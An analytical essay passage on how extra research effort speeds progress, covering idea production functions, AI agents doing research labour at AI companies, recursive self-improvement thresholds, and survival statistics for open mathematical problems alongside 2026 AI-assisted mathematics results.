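Economists have tried to estimate directly how much sooner a result would have come with more researchers. Rerunning old methods shows only how much compute, data and technique contributed to the result.

### The idea production function

Most of these estimates use a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and let I be the research effort, usually a number of researchers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods by Epoch AI, write it as

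growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises only 1.4 times, because some researchers repeat or obstruct each other's work. The exponent β describes how problems get harder as the easy improvements run out. If β is 0, the same staff can keep improving the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the level of technology doubles. The constant θ sets the starting pace.

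Suppose 100 researchers initially improve a technology by 10 percent a year. The table shows what another 100 researchers would add under two choices of the exponents.

| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement after 20 years, 100 researchers | 4.0-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Improvement after 20 years, 200 researchers | 9.0-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Time to first doubling, 100 researchers | 8.3 years | 23.3 years |
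| Time to first doubling, 200 researchers | 4.1 years | 16.5 years |
| Time from first to second doubling, 200 researchers | 5.9 years | 132 years |

The extra people more than double the improvement in the first field but hardly change it in the second, mostly because the problems there get harder so quickly. For a fixed target, though, the percentage by which extra staff shorten the wait depends only on λ. Doubling the staff divides the wait by 2^λ, which cuts it by half in the first field and by 29 percent in the second.

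If research effort grows steadily, the technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. Economists call this ratio the *returns to research*. The ratio is 2 in the first field and 0.17 in the second. The formula has no minimum duration for any step, so it does not account for serial time.

### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) looked at industries, products and firms and found that research effort was rising substantially while progress per unit of effort was falling sharply. In their best-known example, Moore's law, doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

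The 18-fold increase accumulated over many doublings of density. If density doubled every two years for 45 years, each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1, so each doubling of productivity makes further progress almost nine times as hard. From 1948 to 2014, American research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year and productivity by only 1.41 percent.

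One objection is that these measures miss new kinds of product. When Nvidia made its graphics chips usable for other calculations, the makers of AlexNet gained the equivalent of roughly a decade of ordinary hardware improvement. A count of transistors per chip doesn't include this gain. If the people who did Nvidia's work are counted as researchers, they even seem to lower research productivity, because the measure includes their effort but not its result.

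Productivity figures for a whole economy should in principle include new products, but statisticians struggle to value products that people use for little or no money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The benefit to users was much larger than the companies' revenue. The measured fall in research productivity is therefore probably real for established products but somewhat exaggerated for innovation as a whole.

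It is also hard to decide whose effort to count. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but the fall depended on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't work out which researchers to count. Some of the people who made lighting cheaper were not working on lighting, and prerequisites often come from people working on something else in this way.

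Erdil and colleagues have a more basic doubt about whether the data can show that adding researchers had any effect. American productivity and the number of researchers both rose fairly steadily from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, but any two series that rise together look related, even if neither affects the other. The 67 yearly figures provide only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect. They still allow that research may be useful, but conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers raised American productivity needs other reasons for thinking so.

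### Chess programs and other software

Computer chess has better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day, and progress by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well.

The estimates for 2013 to 2024 are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, so the returns to research are about 0.83. Doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31 percent. These data show that effort matters, but developers may also run more tests when they see promising ideas, which would make the tests look more useful than they are.

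When economists have little data, they often divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort. This shortcut can be misleading: for Stockfish, it gives 55 percent divided by 23 percent, or 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate.

In 2020, Stockfish's efficiency jumped when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues fitted a model that allows for sudden jumps, but jumps of this size were uncommon even in its simulations. Nobody could have predicted the jump's timing from the number of tests.

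For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one rate of progress for the whole period, and they measured effort by the number of published authors.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Returns to research (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Solving logical formulas, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
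| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to ship goods. All four central estimates are far above the 0.3 or so for the American economy, so extra effort seems to achieve more in software. But counting authors leaves out the growing computing power they used for experiments. If faster computers produced some of the progress, the table overstates how much came from researchers.

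The Decoder reports a more direct measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. They made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step, and estimated that each 1 percent of speedup took about 16 hours of work. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, or three person-years. METR considers the figure very uncertain. Most of the time went into ideas that didn't work.

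### When an eminent scientist dies

The idea production function treats researchers as interchangeable, but their influence over one another can also affect when breakthroughs come. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to subfields of the life sciences after a leading scientist died prematurely. These deaths work much like an experiment because their timing has little to do with how promising the subfield is.

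After a star scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more. In a 2015 working paper covering 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase at 8.6 percent on average. The newcomers' articles built on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The economists conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a star, and that stars tend to keep control of their fields "a bit too long".

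Outsiders may sensibly avoid competing with the best person in a subfield, even if that person blocks nobody. But the star was gone from every subfield in the study, and outsiders still avoided those more hostile to ideas from outside. This suggests that colleagues who controlled money, jobs or opinion also kept people out.

The study supports the view that a community's judgement can delay useful work, but it doesn't show by how many years, and an average rise of 8.6 percent is modest. It also concerns the life sciences, where a laboratory may depend more on grants and senior approval than a programmer does. The result matters for AI mainly because it shows a problem with measuring research effort only by headcount. After its leader dies, a subfield can gain new approaches without becoming larger, and a production function that includes only headcount would miss the change.

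### AI systems as research labour

Since early 2026, AI companies have added research labour far faster than they could have hired people, so they are a current test of what extra labour buys. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

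Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's own work is risky. The rise from under 1 percent is too large to come only from errors in judging the work, but the exact share could easily be wrong.

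OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the hours worked by the company's researchers and their coding agents. Until June 2026, the researchers worked more hours than the agents. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. But a day of agent work is not necessarily equivalent to a day of human work. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once more than half the time.

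These figures measure activity, and estimates of what it achieves vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document that puts the figure at about 4 times. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that writing eight times as much code at least doubles each researcher's output, provided that each line is as useful as before. In one simple model, output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The assumption that each line stays as useful is the weakest, because agents make it easy to write code that a person would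 not have bothered with.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI researchers have become noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

### Can AI progress sustain itself?

If AI systems do research, better AI means more research effort, which could produce still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, asks when this loop would make progress accelerate even if staff and chips stopped growing. In a simplified form, their condition is

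returns to research × extra effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency > 1

Capability here means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Efficiency means the natural logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain so far. The economists set the returns to research at 1, because the compute-equivalent gain and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They use a figure from past models of 6.5 points of capability per unit of efficiency. One point of capability must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

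The economists roughly estimate that, since coding agents arrived, each point has actually raised research effort by 9 percent. On these numbers, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. To keep efficiency growing at the same rate, those seven points would need to triple research effort, but at 9 percent each they don't quite double it. The economists conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

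A loop that can't sustain itself may still speed up progress. If staff and chips keep growing and the other relationships stay constant, a loop of this strength would eventually make efficiency grow about 2.4 times as fast as it would without the loop. The 15 percent threshold therefore separates a runaway process from one that still needs outside inputs, and progress may be fast in either case.

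The 15 percent estimate is also fragile. It relies on dividing growth rates, a shortcut that gave returns nearly three times too high for Stockfish. With Stockfish's returns of 0.83, the threshold would rise to about 19 percent. But the same paper cites an estimate that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year once later stages of training are included. If that is right and research effort only tripled, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold is 7 percent, which the current 9 percent already exceeds. Effort may also have grown much more than threefold, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

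### Compute, review or ideas

More labour achieves little if something else is scarce, and the most obvious candidate is compute for experiments. By one estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other work that did not feed directly into a released model.

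A rule of thumb from economics is that if a company spends efficiently, a 1 percent increase in one input raises total research effort by 1 percent times that input's share of spending. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, doubling labour alone would raise research effort by 26 percent. Adding 3.1 agent-days to each human day would raise it by only 60 percent, even if an agent were as good as a person. The gain would be smaller still if every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test.

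On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on a new model called Astra to more secure facilities for safety reasons. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 percent, but allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if compute were scarce. This doesn't show that the replacement experiments were worth much, because chips cost almost as much when idle, so even a mediocre experiment was better than none.

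Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. A good researcher can often learn as much from a small experiment as a careless one learns from a large one, but not when testing ideas that, like the transformer, are useful mainly at large scale.

Review is another possible limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of it. Faster coding then runs into the limit Amdahl described, because it doesn't shorten the time people spend checking. The review limit looks easier to remove than a shortage of chips, because companies can automate part of the checking or accept more risk. OpenAI reports that some of its teams already receive fewer requests for help from researchers, who now use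 agents to find faults in their experiments.

A shortage of good ideas would be harder to fix. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, six AI models started from the already highly optimised record of March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. At OpenAI, very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. In a 2025 study by Si and colleagues, people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, but highly rated ideas may not produce good results.

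If agents improve only some parts of a system, progress comes in spurts. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute. Even if agents reduced the compute for one to zero, the total would fall only by half, and further progress would depend on the other process. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. A program that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can at most double its speed, however many agents work on it.

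Of the three limits, compute is the one best supported by evidence for now. It is also the only one that more capable agents can't remove directly, although they could reduce how much compute each experiment needs. A lack of ideas may matter more for breakthroughs, since agents seem to contribute most to well-defined tasks where success is easy to measure.

### Is the effect only delayed?

People who expect rapid acceleration can argue that it is too early to see it. OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its researchers only in June. An improvement an agent finds in August still has to pass larger-scale tests and go into a full training run before it appears in a released model. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks during the summer for safety reasons, which makes a change of pace in 2026 harder to see.

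Two of the paper's authors are cautious about its result. In a note on the work (METR, 2026), they list possible bottlenecks in data, compute and experiments but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities" and describe their calibration as a loose first draft.

If the effect is only delayed, models should improve faster than before over the next year or so, even without faster growth in computing power. If compute is the limit, improvement should continue to follow the supply of chips, whatever share of the work Claude leads. To tell these cases apart, outsiders need figures that the companies mostly don't publish, such as spending on people, experiments and agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital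 instead of labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests the easier method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

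## How long open problems last: survival statistics and the mathematics results of 2026

Lists of hard open problems provide more direct evidence about when individual breakthroughs come than measurements of research effort do. Mathematics has the best lists, because a mathematical problem usually has an exact wording, a date when it was posed and, once solved, a proof that others can check.

### A survival curve for conjectures

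A *conjecture* is a statement that mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved, though there is usually some reason to believe it. In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected the conjectures it could find on Wikipedia. It recorded when each one was posed and, if it had been resolved, when that happened, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes the results.

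The average age at which conjectures were resolved underestimates how long conjectures stay open, because it leaves out the ones that are still open. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are alive at the end of a study. AI Impacts used the standard solution from medicine, the *Kaplan-Meier estimator*. If s conjectures were resolved at a given age, out of n that had been open and under observation until then, the estimator multiplies the estimated share still open by 1 − s/n.

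Suppose a list has five conjectures. Three were solved after 10, 40 and 90 years, and two are still open after 20 and 60 years. At age 10, one of the five is solved, so the survival curve, which estimates the share still open at each age, drops to 80 percent. Only three conjectures can be counted at age 40, because one has already been solved and another is only 20 years old. One of the three is solved at that age, so the curve drops to two-thirds of 80 percent, or 53 percent. At age 90 the only remaining conjecture is solved, and the curve drops to zero. That last drop depends on a single conjecture, so the far end of such a curve is unreliable.

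An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits AI Impacts' data closely, leaving out the final point, at 750 years, where the surviving share is zero. On an exponential curve the hazard rate is constant:

hazard rate = ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.6 percent a year

The chance of a solution within ten years is 1 − 2^(−10/117), or about 6 percent, whether the conjecture has been open for 300 years or a week.

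That is surprising, because the easy problems should be solved first, leaving the harder ones. Growth in the number of mathematicians may have offset this effect, or the list may be misleading. Bergal names several biases. People may remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved it, which would make the half-life too short. Some conjectures may be famous because they are especially hard, which would make it too long. Questions answered within a month also rarely become notable conjectures.

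Bergal suggests that the curve could serve as a starting estimate for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones. Some do, such as whether NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, which has an exact wording and a known age. But there is no agreed statement of what it would take to make an AI system reliably pursue its makers' goals, so it is unclear when that problem was first posed or how anyone would know it had been solved.

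### The chance that an old problem falls soon

Another method starts from one problem's own record of failure. Suppose that a problem has a constant hazard rate r, that nobody knows r, and that at the outset every value of r seems equally plausible, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. As in the model of independent search, a problem with rate r survives for T years with probability e^(−rT). After T years, the weight on each rate is therefore

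weight on r = T · e^(−rT)

where the factor T makes the weights add up to one. To find the chance that the problem survives another t years, one averages e^(−rt) over all rates, using these weights:

∫₀^∞ T · e^(−rT) · e^(−rt) dr = T / (T + t)

The chance that somebody solves it within those t years is therefore

t / (T + t)

By 2026, a problem that AI researchers have worked on since the Dartmouth workshop has been open for 70 years. The rule gives it a 10/80, or 12.5 percent, chance of being solved in the next ten years and even odds of lasting another 70. The conjecture curve gives only half as high a chance of a solution in the next ten years. The two methods agree for a problem about 164 years old, and the rule gives a higher chance than the curve for any younger problem.

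It is much too hopeful about new problems. If a problem has been open for one year, the rule gives a 91 percent chance that somebody will solve it within ten. The uniform prior causes this, because it treats a rate between 10 and 11 solutions a year as no less plausible than a rate between 0 and 1. A forecaster can correct for it by adding M years of imaginary failure to the record:

t / (M + T + t)

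Setting M at 100 means assuming a chance of about 1 percent in the first year. The one-year-old problem's chance then falls to 9 percent and the 70-year-old problem's to 5.6 percent. The choice of M is a judgement, but it matters less as the real record gets longer.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual task a person can. Davidson's central estimate was about an 8 percent chance by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave 1 to 18 percent. The simple rule, counting from the Dartmouth workshop, would have given 19 percent.

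Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the semi-informative priors model as a sequence of trials, each of which succeeds or fails. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that nobody can identify a "first trial", let alone give it a sensible probability. This objection is fair for general intelligence but weaker for a conjecture, because the date it was posed gives a starting point for counting trials.

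### Choosing the clock

Davidson also considered clocks that count researcher-years or compute instead of calendar years. The formula stays the same, but T is now the total effort so far and t is the effort still to come. If the next decade brings as much effort as all previous years combined, the chance of a solution in that decade is 50 percent. The table applies different clocks to the same problem, which has been open for 70 years, and assumes steady growth throughout.

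| What the clock counts | Next ten years compared with the past 70 | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.14 times | 12.5% |
| Effort that doubles every 20 years | 0.45 times | 31% |
| Effort that doubles every 10 years | Equal | 50% |
| Compute that doubles every 2 years | 31 times | 97% |
| Compute that doubles every 6 months | About a million times | 99.9999% |

The forecast therefore depends on what the clock counts, and the record of failure can't show what it should count. It should count whatever limits progress. Compute would have been a reasonable choice for recognising photographs after 1986, but an absurd one for teaching a one-layer perceptron exclusive-or, which no amount of compute can do. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs a theory of what limits progress on the problem.

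If effort on a problem has been doubling steadily for much longer than one doubling time, the problem has a 50 percent chance of being solved in each further doubling time, whatever its age. That is a constant hazard rate, so growing effort could explain why the conjecture curve is exponential. For this explanation to fit, the effort on each conjecture would have to have doubled only every 117 years. Mathematics as a profession has probably grown much faster than that, but mathematicians have also spread over many more problems.

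### Problems that few people had tried

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems added a lot of effort to mathematics within months, and much of it went into problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester (not the economist who studied research productivity), started listing these problems on a website in 2023. By September 2026 the list had 1,217 problems, 652 of them open.

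Many Erdős problems had stayed open more from lack of attention than from lack of ideas. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, mostly before AI could do much. The Erdős problems site listed almost 1,000 problems by then, so the rate was more than 6 percent a year, ten times the rate for conjectures on Wikipedia. Some of the 111 changed status because somebody had rediscovered an old solution.

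AI systems were also good at finding solutions that already existed. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers, and that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution.

At Christmas 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, also mistook a problem that Erdős had resolved in 1977 for an open one. By 4 January 2026 they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another Erdős problem, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof. They had noticed that the model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they made this one sound easier than it was.

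Two teams led by or based at Google DeepMind reported how many problems they had tried as well as how many they had solved. In January 2026 one reported that it had tried 700 problems marked as open, solved four and found old solutions to nine more. In May the other reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the agent's nine results were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of a larger question. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

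Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. People may have spent only a few weeks working on such a problem, even if Erdős posed it in 1960. If age is measured by effort, the rule then predicts a quick solution.

Other early results were similar. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes a test of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes programs and repeatedly improves them, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. One of the mathematicians involved thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results within a few months. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old open question about an optimisation method. The model repeatedly produced wrong proofs, from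 which Ryu kept the correct steps. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later.

### Problems that many people had tried

Neglect can't explain the results that began in May 2026. The *unit distance problem* asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly the same distance apart. A well-chosen grid gives many such pairs, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could give many more. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found one that does, using tools from a distant field, algebraic number theory. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks and applied related methods to other problems.

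The *Jacobian conjecture*, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near a given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample that he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. Although such an example is hard to find, it is easy to check by calculation.

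Both results are disproofs, and most mathematicians had believed the unit distance conjecture. When researchers expect a statement to be true, few of them spend years looking for a counterexample, even if the problem is famous. Those expectations may have delayed some of these results as much as the difficulty of the problems did.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, from an early version of Astra, and said that nobody had made progress on the main question in any of the problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, and OpenAI changed the wording. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each result. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

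### A test that counts the failures

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test to supply that number. From the 652 open Erdős problems, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. Any solution had to be important enough for a high-level journal. Five AI models made one attempt at each, without human help or internet access, and with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in *Lean*, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

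GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. The Lean requirement probably lowered the scores, since a model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it. OpenAI's unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra and larger budgets, which brought the total to five of the 68 problems and the cost to more than $220,000. One of the five was Erdős's problem 1, from 1931, which he called "perhaps my first serious problem". It was probably his oldest open problem. It asks how large the numbers in a set must be if every subset has a different sum. Erdős thought the largest of n such numbers had to grow in proportion to 2^n, and Astra disproved this.

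For a given model, most problems seem to be either within reach or far out of it, with only a few in between where success depends on luck. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in some attempts but not others. On 56 other conjectures, it failed in all 172 attempts. Overall, about 7 percent of these attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, six successes out of six on a given conjecture would happen only about once in seven million times.

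A model's results can change with human guidance or a different problem. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on this test weeks after Alpöge had used the model to refute the Jacobian conjecture.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks them. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

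| Attempt | Problems tried | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind-led team, January 2026 | 700 marked as open | 4, plus 9 already in print | 0.6% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| Astra, one attempt each | 68 difficult conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| Astra, all attempts | The same 68 | 5 | 7% |
| Anyone, by 29 October | The same 68 | 17 | 25% |

Neglected problems may be solved more often than difficult ones, but the table doesn't establish this, because the models improved from row to row and Bloom chose his 68 problems after AI systems had already solved many of the easier ones.

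### The state of OpenAI's claims

The release that solved many of the 68 came on 6 October and contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published what it considered significant. Dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives 9 percent, doesn't yield a success rate, because a group can contain several solutions or only a partial one, and the company left out results it thought minor.

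The age of the problems is uncertain too. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions, because they are so specific or contradict what experts believed. Any that it did pose are too recent to count as long-standing problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about whether the model had posed any.

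In late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

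OpenAI made its largest claims separately. Three of the problems involved are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. One of the three is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge worked on at Anthropic.

| Claim | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down (OpenAI) | 8 September | Has a Lean proof, which doesn't match the accompanying paper |
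| Kakeya conjecture, on rotating a needle in little space (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI published the model's output for experts to study |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how fast programs can be (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI published the model's output for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory in physics is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | 26 October | A committee of five physicists accepted the Lean proof on 10 November |
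| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Several independent programs confirmed the Lean proof |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the problem had been open for roughly 90 years. The model took about 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution.

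The Yang–Mills result covers only half of its Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is still open and requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. The new proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that with "ten Balabans" somebody would have finished the proof by the 1990s. This is one expert's opinion after the event, but if he is right, the ideas were ready and a shortage of people delayed the result by about 30 years. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

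### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the spacing of the prime numbers to a formula now called the zeta function. He hypothesized that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on one line. If he was right, the number of primes strays as little as possible from the formula that estimates it. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers working out what follows if the hypothesis is true.

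Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as it is usually stated, and several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, had accepted every step. An error would require unnoticed faults in all of these programs. The Clay Institute's rules still require publication and a wait of at least two years before it considers awarding a prize.

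In March, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said that a proof would almost certainly need new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He later suggested 2050 as a date for a proof that used AI. Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say whether it contains either new mathematics or a new connection.

There may also be a second proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians, who are still checking it, months before Alpöge's announcement. At a hazard rate of 0.6 percent a year, the chance of an independent solution within a year of another is only about 1 in 170. If Masullo's proof holds, it would suggest that earlier work had made the problem solvable without AI too, and that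 AI brought the solution forward by months instead of decades.

Navier–Stokes is a less clear case of the same kind. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on it when OpenAI announced its solution. They accused the company of using their ideas, which it denied. On 20 November they announced a stronger result. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it. If the accusation were true, the two solutions wouldn't be independent and would reveal little about readiness.

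### Does a constant hazard rate survive?

Until 2026 the conjecture curve fit the Millennium problems well. The Clay Institute chose seven problems in 2000, and with a half-life of 117 years, one of them should have been solved in the next 26 years. One was, the Poincaré conjecture. In August 2026 the other six still looked out of reach for AI. If Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis both count as solved, two of those six were then solved within three months. With a 117-year half-life, the chance of two or more being solved in a single year is about one in 1,900.

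Bloom's 68 conjectures are a better test, because he chose them before anybody knew which would be settled. At 0.6 percent a year, 0.1 of them should have been settled in three months. The t/(T + t) rule on a calendar clock predicts fewer than 0.6, even if all of them were only 30 years old, which is about the minimum since Erdős died in 1996. In fact, 17 were settled, so the hazard rate on this list rose more than a hundredfold.

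An effort clock can explain the change. The rule gives a 25 percent chance of a solution when new effort equals a third of all past effort. That would mean AI systems did a third as much useful work on these problems in three months as mathematicians had done in several decades. This isn't absurd, given that a company can run a model thousands of times at once. But nobody has measured the past effort, so the rule can explain the result only afterwards.

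The failures fit a smooth hazard rate less well. Astra's 172 failed attempts on 56 conjectures suggest that more work by the same model would have achieved little on most of them. A new system seems to solve the problems within its reach quickly, and then the hazard rate for the rest falls until a better system appears. Solutions would then come in bursts that depend on when new models are released. This is still a guess, since there are only a few months of data and 51 of the 68 conjectures were still open at the end of October.

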